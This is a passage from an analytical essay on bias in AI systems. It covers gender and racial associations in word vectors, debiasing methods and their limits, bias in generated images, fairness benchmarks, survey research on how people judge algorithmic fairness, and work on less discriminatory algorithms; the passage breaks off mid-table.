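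They then scored 50 occupations by how close each was to female words and compared the scores with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. So the vectors, learned from text alone, contained fairly accurate information about the labor market.

The link between African American names and unpleasant words is different because it doesn't reflect any fact about the people who have those names. It also resembles a prejudice that keeps people from getting jobs. In an experiment that Caliskan and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with European American names were 50% more likely to lead to an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found the same link when they tested names from that experiment. Employers therefore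 have a good reason not to use word vectors with this association to rank applicants, even though the finding doesn't prove that language causes the discrimination.

The same procedure produced both the prejudice and the labor market information. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about a draft of the paper, Narayanan divides the associations into prejudices, facts about the world and innocuous preferences. He writes that "algorithms don't have a good way of telling these apart", so people have to do it.

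### Removing gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method for removing gender stereotypes while keeping the rest of what the vectors contain. It has three main steps.

1. Find a gender direction. The researchers subtracted "he" from "she", "man" from "woman" and so on for ten pairs, then calculated the direction that these differences had most in common. A single pair would be unreliable, since "man" also appears in phrases like "man the station".
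2. Choose which words are properly gendered. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the collection. All the others counted as neutral.
3. Remove the gender direction from every neutral word.

If w is a word's vector and g is the gender direction, both of length 1, the last step replaces w with

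(w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The top line subtracts the part of w that points along g, and the bottom line restores the vector's length to 1. Suppose "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8) and the first number represents gender. Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), and restoring the length gives (0, 1), which is equally close to "he" and "she".

A further, optional step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to each neutral word, such as "babysit". But it also removes a useful distinction, since English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

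The method worked well by its own measure. Crowd workers rated the top 150 analogies before and after the change, and the share that a majority judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to ..." changed from "nurse" to "physician". The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

The second step is a value judgment. "Queen" and "nurse" both lie on the female side, and nothing in the geometry shows that one should stay there and the other should move. The researchers left "queen" in place because being female is part of what the word means, and moved "nurse" because they thought a job shouldn't imply a gender. Few people would object to either choice, but other words are harder. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) removed the words that the method classed as gendered from the vocabulary. The most strongly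 female words left included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", so the method had treated these as neutral, though a medical search engine would have reason to keep the association between "breastfeeding" and women.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call the choice of words "subjective" and say it should ideally depend on the application. They acknowledge that the link between "he" and "computer programmer" might be a useful statistic for some purposes, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality. Their recommendation is reasonable, and it is also a value judgment.

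### What remains after the correction

Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the gender information remains after the correction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, half male and half female, and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original association for 88.9% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

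To see why this happens, suppose that "nurse" and "receptionist" have high values on both the gender number and a second number, while "captain" has low values on both. Setting every word's gender number to zero doesn't change the second number, so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". If a program learns that a few words with a high second number were associated with women before the change, it can guess which other words were too.

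The clusters probably picked up some legitimate meaning, since the test included words like "breastfeeding". But the researchers also looked at professions separately. They counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbors were words originally associated with men, and compared this with the profession's own original gender association. The correlation was 0.75 before the correction and 0.61 after it, so stereotypes about jobs also survived, although somewhat weakened.

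A program that screens résumés can disadvantage women without using the word "she", because it can learn to prefer applicants whose résumés contain words that cluster with other words associated with men. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that debiasing methods mostly hide this bias. The same worry applies to chatbots that express no prejudice when asked directly but still make prejudiced associations. Bai and colleagues addressed it in a 2024 paper on measuring implicit bias in "explicitly unbiased" language models.

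### Accurate or right?

Even if a method could remove an association completely, people might have reasons to keep it. Deery and Bailey distinguish a system's descriptive accuracy, which is whether it reflects how things are, from its normative correctness, which is whether it reflects how they ought to be.

We want a camera to be accurate. Deery and Bailey imagine one called the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur the face of someone robbing a store, so the police would lose evidence they needed. We expect more than accuracy from people. Someone who makes a sexist remark can't excuse it by pointing out that it accurately reflects how people around them talk.

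Language models often learn associations that are normatively wrong because they accurately reflect their training texts. For example, their word vectors link "woman" with "homemaker" because the texts do. Deery and Bailey argue that this creates a dilemma for developers. Removing the link discards accurate information, including evidence of sexism that could help people fight it, but keeping the link may spread it. The model's output reaches many more people than the original texts did, and some of what those people write will train later models.

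Nothing in the meaning of "woman" connects it with "homemaker", so the vectors are accurate only about how people use the word, and perhaps not even about that. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that web text underrepresents marginalized people and overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views. If they are right, a company can't defend a model's biases by saying that they accurately reflect how people talk. Deery and Bailey accept that the dilemma arises only for accurate models, but point out that even a model trained on everything anyone had ever said would be biased.

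The dilemma is also easier to avoid than they suggest, because a sociologist can study a copy of the original vectors while an employer uses corrected ones. The conflict is unavoidable only when a single output has to serve both purposes. For example, image search results for "CEO" both inform people about the world and influence what they think a CEO looks like.

### Correcting the output

Deery and Bailey think it is often better to leave the model unchanged and control its outputs. Orchestras did something similar when they put auditioning musicians behind a screen. The screen stopped the judges' prejudices from affecting who got the job, without removing the prejudices themselves.

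How much to control depends on what the system is for. Suppose each of the following systems has to deal with the sentence "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave."

- A speech recognition program should write it down word for word. People who rely on live captions need to know what a politician actually said.
- A translation program should translate it accurately, though it has some choice of words.
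- An image captioning program has many accurate captions to choose from, so it has no reason to label a photograph of a woman kitesurfing "disobedient wife".
- A chatbot that someone asks how obedient a wife should be must not give this sentence as its own answer. It could still report that someone else had said it.

The same words are acceptable from the first system but not from the last, so no single list of forbidden sentences would work for all four. Poibeau interviewed only a few engineers, think tank members and regulators, but they also preferred regulating applications to regulating the models behind them.

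Correcting the output has its own weaknesses. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate used to render "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor". In 2018 Google began offering both versions. But when Deery and Bailey entered a Turkish passage saying that John's brother was a nurse, the program still produced "She is a nurse." The new feature corrected isolated sentences but did not help the program use context.

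So both approaches can leave the underlying association in place. One advantage of correcting the output is that people can test for the harm they are worried about. An employer can change the name on a résumé and see whether its ranking changes, without knowing anything about vectors.

### What "bias" means for generated text and images

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, share Muralidharan and colleagues' worry about using "bias" as a neutral word. No learning system is free of bias in that sense, so a company can treat people who demand an unbiased system as if they were asking for something impossible. Those people usually want the system to stop contributing to racism, sexism and other injustices.

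Edenberg and Wood's main example is Lensa, an app that turns a user's photographs into artistic portraits. Its maker, Prisma Labs, built it on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on billions of pictures and captions from the web. In 2022 a reporter found that the app portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and warriors but gave her, an Asian woman, pictures of herself topless or in skimpy clothes. Prisma made such images harder to produce and explained that the underlying model reflected the biases of the internet. On its website, the company said that it, like the model's creators, acknowledged "the possibility of societal biases."

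The explanation may be true, but it doesn't excuse Prisma. The company chose a model trained on unfiltered web content, and pornography made up much of what the image databases contained under "Asian", so the result was predictable. Edenberg and Wood therefore think that tracing bias to its source can make matters worse if everyone then blames society instead of the company.

Even so, the neutral sense is useful for cases like the correlation of 0.90 between word vectors and women's share of jobs. It would be hasty to call that correlation either an injustice in the vectors or harmless. Edenberg and Wood themselves see value in specifying which groups a bias affects and where in a system it arises, but they object to stopping there.

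They also draw on a distinction from the researcher Kate Crawford. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds something, such as a loan or an interview, from someone because of their group. A representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group. Lensa didn't deny the reporter anything, so fairness measures that compare decisions or error rates would miss the problem. Representational harms are often small in any one output but add up, because millions of people may use the same few models.

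Edenberg and Wood admit that replacing "bias" with "justice" wouldn't end the disagreement, but, like Sen, they think people can act on clear cases without settling it. They follow Rawls, who thought any reasonable theory of justice has to condemn racial discrimination, and a theory that doesn't would need revising.

### When a model should treat groups differently

One simple test for harmful associations is to change the group in a question and see whether the answer changes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rely on this test far too much. They reviewed 37 sets of questions that test language models for bias and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But a model is mistaken, rather than fair, if it denies that US law requires men and not women to register for the draft,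 or that a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews.

Wang and colleagues sort tests into three kinds. Fact-based tests concern how the world is, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Value-based tests concern how it should be, such as whether employers should make more effort to recruit that group. Correlation tests leave unclear which of the two they measure. If a model completes "The woman worked as ..." with "a nurse" more often than it does "The man worked as ...", the difference might reflect a fact or a stereotype, and the test can't distinguish them. More than half of the earlier tests were correlation tests. Wang and colleagues connect this problem to a 2021 paper in which Blodgett and colleagues listed pitfalls in fairness tests, including flaws in how the tests define and measure stereotypes.

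They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of their own, half of them fact-based and half value-based. In each half, the right answer treats two groups differently for some questions and the same for others. They calculated two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

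Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where it should distinguish between groups, and wrongly distinguishes between them in 200 of another 1,000 where it should treat them the same. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treated groups the same would have a difference awareness of zero.

They tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

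The researchers then added instructions, such as to avoid bias and stereotypes, which lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the scores are out of date, but the flaw in the older tests doesn't depend on which model is tested.

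The fact-based questions are more convincing than the value-based ones because anyone can look up the answers, and knowing the law on religious hiring doesn't commit anyone to approving of it. The answers to the value-based questions depend on the researchers' own values. One set assumes that employers should make extra efforts to recruit underrepresented groups, and another that some people should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. A model's "wrong" answers to these questions may just reflect different values from the researchers'. Wang and colleagues recognize this, and tell users to choose the sets whose values they share and not to average the scores.

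### Sorting the cases

An association is clearly harmful if people with very different ideas of fairness all have reason to object to it and nobody would lose anything worth keeping if it were removed. It is mixed if it is harmful in some uses but not in others, and contested if people who agree about the facts and the use still disagree about whether it is harmful. Four features help to sort associations into these categories: whether they are false, whether they degrade people, whether they are irrelevant to the task, and whether someone uses them to make a decision about a person.

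| Example | False? | Degrading? | Irrelevant to the task? | Decides something about a person? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A captioning program labels a person as an animal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Clear |
| An app turns a woman's ordinary photographs into nudes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Clear |
| A model thinks a defendant guiltier because of dialect | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear |
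| A model knows that most nurses are women | No | No | Depends on the task | Depends on the use | Mixed |
| A search for "CEO" shows mostly men | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | Contested |

The first two cases are clearly harmful because both programs fail at their own task and insult someone. The captioning program is supposed to describe what is in the picture, and the app is supposed to make flattering portraits. It is just as clearly harmful for a program to use a slur as its own description of a person. A slur isn't exactly false, so the objection has to be that it is degrading and irrelevant.

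Dialect deserves more attention because the harm is harder to see. Suppose two defendants give the same alibi, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and a model rates the first as more likely to be guilty. The text never mentions race, so a filter for racial terms would find nothing. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports evidence of such prejudice in AI decisions.

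Even if courts convict speakers of one dialect more often, a defendant's dialect should not count as evidence of guilt. Conviction rates partly reflect how earlier courts treated those speakers, and a trial is supposed to establish what this defendant did. This makes the case easier than the COMPAS dispute, which was about predicting what people would do later. Someone who thinks that only calibration matters for predictions can still agree that a speaker's dialect doesn't make an alibi less credible.

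The statistic about nurses is useful in some applications and harmful in others. A model needs it to answer a question about the labor market, but an employer who used it to rank applicants would be penalizing men for what other men do. Translation falls somewhere in between. If 90% of nurses were women, a program that translated every nurse's pronoun as "she" would be right nine times out of ten and wrong about every man. The program could keep the statistic and still avoid this error by using context to choose the pronoun, and offering both when the context doesn't settle the matter.

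### Where the four features fail

None of the features is enough alone to make an association clearly harmful, and some clearly harmful associations lack one or more of them. For example, many harmful stereotypes contain an accurate statistic, and a false picture can be harmless, as when someone asks for a story about a medieval queen who flies to the moon.

Degradation is a better guide, but whether language degrades people depends on who is speaking and why. A transcript has to include the slurs that people used, and members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur for themselves. Some degrading associations contain no insult. Edenberg and Wood describe focus groups in which people with disabilities read a language model's output and recognized stereotypes of disabled people as passive, sad and wanting somebody to "fix" them. A developer with no disability might have found the same text sympathetic.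 Raters often disagree about such cases, so a majority vote can miss them.

Relevance depends on how someone defines the task. Dialect is irrelevant to whether someone is guilty of a crime, but speech recognition software must account for it to transcribe people accurately. If an employer wanted to find applicants who resembled its mostly male staff, an applicant's sex would be relevant.

An association is more serious when it affects a decision about a person, who may lose a job or go to jail as a result. But counting only those associations as clearly harmful would exclude Lensa's portraits and most other representational harms.

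Removing a harmful association can also create a new one. Katzman and colleagues, whom Edenberg and Wood cite, consider a captioning system that drops the word "hijab" because it might be sensitive. The system might then give disrespectful descriptions of women who wear one, or leave them out. The image generator Midjourney blocked some terms for female anatomy because its model had learned to associate them with sexual or violent content, but users could get around the block with British spelling.

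### The sex and race of people in generated images

Pictures are difficult because they have to show details that the request leaves open. A chatbot can write a paragraph about a CEO without mentioning the CEO's sex or race, but a picture of a CEO usually has to suggest both. Edenberg and Wood report that Stable Diffusion produced a white man when users asked for an "assertive firefighter" and a person of color when they asked for a "committed janitor."

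In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so a page of 20 pictures of CEOs that matched this figure would show one woman. Google changed its image search to show more women. Deery and Bailey see a drawback, because someone who looks at the new results might not realize how few women run large companies. They don't say that Google was wrong, and they doubt that the earlier results were accurate. Others will think the benefit outweighs the drawback, because girls who search for "CEO" shouldn't learn that the job is for men. Both sides can accept the 5% figure and still disagree about what the page should show.

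Google's Gemini model had the opposite problem in 2024, when it generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognize when differences between groups matter. People who want more diversity in pictures of CEOs have no reason to defend these pictures, because the Nazis were a specific historical group and the pictures misrepresented who they were. The pictures also obscured the racism at the center of Nazi ideology, so it is hard to see what ideal of justice they served.

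In a less clear example from Wang and colleagues, Gemini recommended the white British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They count this as a mistake of the same kind, but casting is partly a matter of artistic values, and theaters sometimes ignore race on purpose. A historian who asked what the emperor looked like would have a much stronger complaint than a director who asked for casting ideas.

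Most requests for pictures don't concern any particular person or period. For these, a developer could match the real proportions, show groups equally, or let users specify what they want. Wang and colleagues favor human-centered designs for ambiguous requests, such as offering users several options. This works well for a translator choosing between two pronouns, but less well for pictures, because there are too many combinations of sex, race, age and disability to list. The developer still has to choose a default for users who don't specify anything. Poibeau warns that developers' methods for removing bias could also introduce an ideology. Anyone writing a rule that requires models to be ideologically neutral would have to decide which default is neutral.

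People who want accurate pictures of CEOs and people who want more women in them can easily settle part of even this dispute. Both have reason to reject a program that always draws the most typical CEO, because it would never draw a woman, although 5% of real CEOs were women. They agree that a program should draw at least 5 women in every 100 pictures and disagree only about whether it should draw more.

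## How far people agree about what is fair or harmful

People who argue about pictures of CEOs can agree on a minimum standard but disagree about everything beyond it. Surveys show a similar pattern in opinions about decision-making algorithms. Americans of different politics and backgrounds object to algorithms that favor privileged groups, but they disagree about those that favor disadvantaged groups.

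### Fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, surveyed 1,193 US residents. Half read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and half about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Each person saw one of four versions:

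- Fair: the algorithm is equally likely to recommend similar people, whatever their demographic group.
- Affirmative: among similar people, it favors members of groups that have faced discrimination.
- Discriminatory: among similar people, it favors members of groups that have had an advantage.
- Control: the description doesn't mention groups.

The descriptions named no particular groups and avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory". Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. The table gives the differences between the average ratings.

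| Difference in fairness rating | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fair minus discriminatory | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Fair minus affirmative | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Affirmative minus discriminatory | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The 0.2 in the last row could easily be chance, so people thought about as badly of affirmative bail algorithms as of discriminatory ones.

Politics made little difference to most of these judgments. In the hiring study, which version of the algorithm people read about explained about 20% of the variation in fairness ratings, while political differences in how they reacted to each version explained about 2%. Conservatives and liberals held similar opinions of the fair algorithm. They differed most over how much better the affirmative version was than the discriminatory one. The gap in support between those two versions, measured on a seven-point scale, grew by about 0.55 points with each step toward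 the liberal end of a five-point political scale, or 2.2 points from one end to the other. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals like affirmative hiring algorithms about as much as fair ones, and that conservatives find them as unfair as discriminatory ones.

In the bail study, the political split was not statistically significant, but a racial one was. Non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.8 points fairer than white participants did. The two groups did not differ over the other bail algorithms or any of the hiring algorithms, and neither study found a significant gender split. Lima and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), found that racial groups agreed about which facts a bail algorithm should use, so people may agree about the inputs and still disagree about giving one group priority.

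The consensus in favor of the fair algorithm doesn't settle the dispute about the invented bank. The bank fits the description of "fair" because it treats applicants with the same files alike. But the bank's critic objects that injustice gave one group weaker qualifications, and nobody told the participants about that.

### Which fairness measure people prefer

Three experiments published between 2018 and 2020 tested which statistical measure best matches people's idea of fairness, and each gave a different answer.

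Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked online workers which of two equally accurate algorithms was more discriminatory, showing them each algorithm's predictions for ten imaginary people and what happened to each person. After each answer, a program chose the next comparison to narrow down which of four fairness measures the participant seemed to be following. Demographic parity fitted the answers of 80 of 100 people when the algorithms predicted crime, and 73 of 100 when they predicted skin cancer. The researchers had expected people to care about error rates in the first case and accuracy in the second.

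Demographic parity may have fitted the most people partly because it is the easiest measure to see, requiring only a count of the predictions. When the researchers tried an interface that calculated the measures, demographic parity fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. They found little variation by politics, but only 19% of their participants were conservative, so they could have missed a sizable difference.

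Participants also chose between algorithms. One was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and another was right for 86% of each. More people chose accuracy over equality when the stakes were high, as with cancer, than when they were low, as with flu. Anyone who preferred the second algorithm accepted less accurate predictions for both sexes to remove the gap between them. Philosophers who make the levelling-down objection would say that these people made a mistake.

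Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. Participants usually thought it fairest to divide the money in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates, so applicants with rates of 70% and 40% would get about $31,800 and $18,200. The researchers call this "calibrated fairness", which differs from calibration within groups. In a second study, 1,800 people also learned each applicant's race. With rates of 70% and 40%, they thought an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better payer, but only if the better payer was white. Saxena and colleagues take results like this as support for affirmative action.

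Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness*, asked 502 people to choose between two imperfect bail algorithms, each of which treated white and Black defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another. About 55% preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, about 16% preferred equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. When the choice was between equal false positive rates and equal chances of bail, and the inequality hurt white defendants, 47% chose equal false positive rates and 16% chose equal chances of bail. That result is hard to reconcile with the popularity of demographic parity in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues.

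In nine of Harrison and colleagues' twelve comparisons, neither algorithm had a statistically significant lead, and at least 24% of participants preferred each one, so a county that chose either would disappoint many people. Participants also distinguished bias from unfairness. Some thought an algorithm that wrongly denied bail to 35% of each race was unbiased, because it treated the races alike, but still unfair, because it made so many mistakes.

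People don't seem to have one fixed measure of fairness. The measure that fits their answers depends on what researchers show them and what they have to give up, so a survey is unlikely to settle whether to use calibration or equalized odds.

People's beliefs about the cause of a gap may matter more. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people, recruited mostly through technical networks, about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. People preferred equal accuracy when they didn't know how well a separate model for each race would do, or knew that the two models would do equally well. When they knew that one race's model would do worse, they tended to think it fairer to keep the difference in accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about whether a shortage of data on one race made people more or less tolerant of a gap. The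 sample was also small and unusual, so the study suggests that beliefs about causes matter but doesn't show exactly how.

### Who is vulnerable to harm

If opinions about fairness depend on beliefs about causes, some apparent disputes about values are partly disputes about facts, and people can change their minds without changing their values. Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 17% of people supported letting an algorithm consider race, but 42% did once they heard that this would make it more accurate.

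Disagreement about affirmative algorithms may have a similar source, since someone who thinks few groups are disadvantaged has less reason to want an algorithm that compensates for disadvantage. When Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups in their country had been marginalized, about 82% named racial minorities, 23% women (or occasionally men), 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. In the hiring study, liberals were more likely than conservatives to name each of these groups.

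*Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), by the psychologist Jake Womick and colleagues, applies this idea to moral disagreement in general. They argue that people across the political spectrum condemn harm to the vulnerable but make different "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially likely to suffer harm or mistreatment. The paper reports twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in all. In one study, which Dolan (2026) describes in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, 400 people judged cases such as students burning an American flag and border officers detaining illegal immigrants. Participants' beliefs about how vulnerable the target was predicted their moral judgments better than their politics did.

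According to *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026), conservatives see immigrants, CEOs, the environment and the Bible as equally vulnerable. Dolan gives a more precise account, in which people on the far right and the far left both rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs, but those on the far right saw a much smaller difference.

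This disagreement seems to be only partly about facts. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier eight-study draft by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, describes assumptions of vulnerability as non-moral beliefs about the world. Some of them can be tested. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, for instance, measured one kind of vulnerability among Black job applicants. Others can't be, since no experiment could measure how vulnerable God is. The questionnaire also covers "mistreatment" and "victimization", and people can't decide whether angry online comments mistreat a CEO without some view of how others ought to treat CEOs.

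It is also unclear how much correcting a factual belief would change anyone's moral view. In one of the twelve studies, 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. Thinking about someone's vulnerability can therefore affect a moral judgment, but the writing task gave people no new information and may only have directed their sympathy.

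Lima and colleagues tested this more directly by telling some participants that employers or courts had long favored privileged groups and that the effects continued. In the bail study, this information led participants to rate actual bail decisions as less fair than other participants did, but it had no detectable effect on their views of any algorithm, including the affirmative one. Apparently, people can accept that a system is unjust and still reject a particular remedy.

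Some of the disagreement may still come from real differences in values. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports two studies in which liberals and conservatives differed partly out of loyalty to their own side and partly because of different moral concerns. Better evidence about who suffers discrimination would probably narrow the dispute over affirmative algorithms, but I doubt it would end it.

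### Disagreement about unsafe text

Companies that train chatbots pay people to judge whether a reply is safe, and these raters disagree too. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents a collection built to study this disagreement, with 1,340 chatbot conversations and more than 2.5 million safety ratings, about 1,900 per conversation, from large and diverse groups of raters. With so many ratings, researchers can see how much people disagree about a particular conversation and whether their ratings differ by age, sex or race.

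Looking at each conversation matters because an average can hide where raters disagree. Suppose 95% of raters agree about each of 80 conversations, and raters split 60–40 on each of another 20. Two random raters would agree about 90% of the time on the first set and 52% of the time on the second, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Across all 100 conversations, they would agree 83% of the time. If raters instead split 90–10 on every conversation, the average would be almost the same, at 82%, but no conversation would be very controversial. A developer could then rely on the majority view for every conversation, but could not do so for the 20 divided conversations in the first example.

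Surveys that estimate a single public view have the same weakness. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) uses ratings from 75 people to estimate one "social preference" among three ideas of fairness for a tool that makes predictions about organ transplants. If half the public cared only about one idea and half only about another, the estimate could fall between the two and match nobody's opinion.

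Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than their values. The DICES paper warns that some disagreement comes from careless raters, badly designed tasks or poor-quality conversations, and that researchers need better ways to tell this apart from sincere disagreement. When people of one background consistently object to a reply that others accept, carelessness is probably not the reason. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that the minority may also be right.

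### What opinion can settle

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate measure of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes research of this kind for assuming that people are good judges of what is fair. The criticism is justified, because finding that 80% of people favor demographic parity would not refute Hedden's argument for calibration.

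Surveys are more useful for testing arguments that start from disagreement. The relativist's argument for leaving algorithms alone relies on people accepting the same facts and still disagreeing. Many survey participants don't accept the same facts, so their disagreement supports that argument less than it seems to. Disagreement in one case also doesn't show that people disagree in others. For example, Americans' division over affirmative hiring algorithms is no reason to think they are equally divided about algorithms that favor the privileged.

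Surveys like these can't show whether a disagreement is reasonable in the sense that Muralidharan and colleagues require, because participants answer quickly and with little information. Saxena and colleagues paid each participant 20 cents, and Harrison and colleagues' survey typically took 14 minutes. With more time and information, participants might disagree less on some questions and more on others. For instance, some people who approved of the "fair" algorithm might stop approving of it if they learned why one group's qualifications were weaker.

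The agreement may also be limited to the United States. Lima, Saxena, Harrison and their colleagues recruited only US residents, and Womick and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply in other countries. A company that operates elsewhere can't assume from these surveys that people there would reject even the discriminatory algorithm.

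## What happens when systems are corrected without agreement

Hospitals, companies and city governments have corrected algorithms without first agreeing on what fairness is. The hospital algorithm improved because its developers found a better target to predict, and the face analysis software improved within months of a critical audit. Many developers have to use the target and records they already have. For them, it matters a lot whether narrowing a gap between groups makes the predictions worse.

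### Equally accurate models

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that for almost any prediction problem, developers could build many models that are equally accurate but make different predictions about particular people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The paper therefore rejects the assumption, which people often make, that a problem has one best model and that any change made for fairness must reduce accuracy.

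Suppose the invented bank has money for 100 loans. Ninety applicants are clearly good risks, and 20 others are competing for the last ten loans. Ten of the 20 belong to the majority and ten to group B, and as far as anyone can tell, each has a 60% chance of repaying. Whichever ten the bank picks, about six will repay. A model that gives more weight to years in the same job might pick nine from the majority, and one that gives more weight to rent payments might pick nine from group B. The bank has no financial reason to prefer either model.

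Black and colleagues conclude that when a model disadvantages a group, a less discriminatory model that performs equally well almost always exists. But developers are unlikely to find it by accident. Each choice they make, such as which data to use, rules out some models, and they usually compare the rest on accuracy alone.

### How much a search can achieve

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how far such a search can go. There must be some limit, because a bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would lend to 80% of the majority and 60% of group B.

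Laufer and colleagues calculated where this limit begins. They score a model by the share of good payers it accepts minus the share of defaulters it accepts (in the simplest version, where the two shares count equally). The highest score a bank can reach while lending to the same share of each group is:

1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ is the size of the group with the higher base rate, n₂ is the size of the other group, n₊ is the number of people who would repay, and n₋ is the number who would default. The invented bank has 1,000 applicants in each group, 1,400 good payers and 600 defaulters, so the limit is 1 − (1,000/1,400 × 0.2), or 0.86. The bank's own policy accepts 1,080 of the good payers and 120 of the defaulters, so its score is 0.77 − 0.20, or 0.57. Since 0.57 is well below 0.86, the bank can't claim that the difference in base rates forces it to lend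 unequally.

Only a bank that knew in advance who would repay could reach 0.86. The invented bank knows only whether each file is strong or weak, so any change that narrows the lending gap lowers its score. To narrow the gap without lowering its score, it would need new information, such as rent records that identify the good payers among people with weak files. Laufer and colleagues also warn that models without a gap are not always available or easy to find.

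They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem. But if the true probabilities are known, a program can quickly find a model that is very nearly the least discriminatory.

Finally, they tried a simple search. They trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, varying only the random sample of training data or the random numbers used in training. They then drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of records, and tested it on another set. The table compares that version with the average of the 100 at predicting which Americans earned more than $50,000.

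| Type of model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | No clear change |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | Random numbers | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +1.2 points |

In three of the four searches, the gap shrank slightly without a clear loss of performance. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, no search clearly reduced it. A method designed to reduce the gap might do better than one that relies on chance.

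A critic who compares models on old records can also mislead people. The critic could propose a lending model that approves every past applicant known to have repaid, and then approves the same share of each group among new applicants. This model would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap among the new applicants, but no bank could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore require a reasonable expectation that the alternative will work on new people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists, given limited data. An alternative counts as better only if it dominates the original on accuracy for each group and on fairness, as option one dominated the county's current tool.

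### Deciding whom to help

Public programs provide stronger evidence that bias can be corrected with little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programs that could help only some of the people or places in need.

| Program | Places available | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
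| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | Too few inspectors for 4,500 properties a year | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
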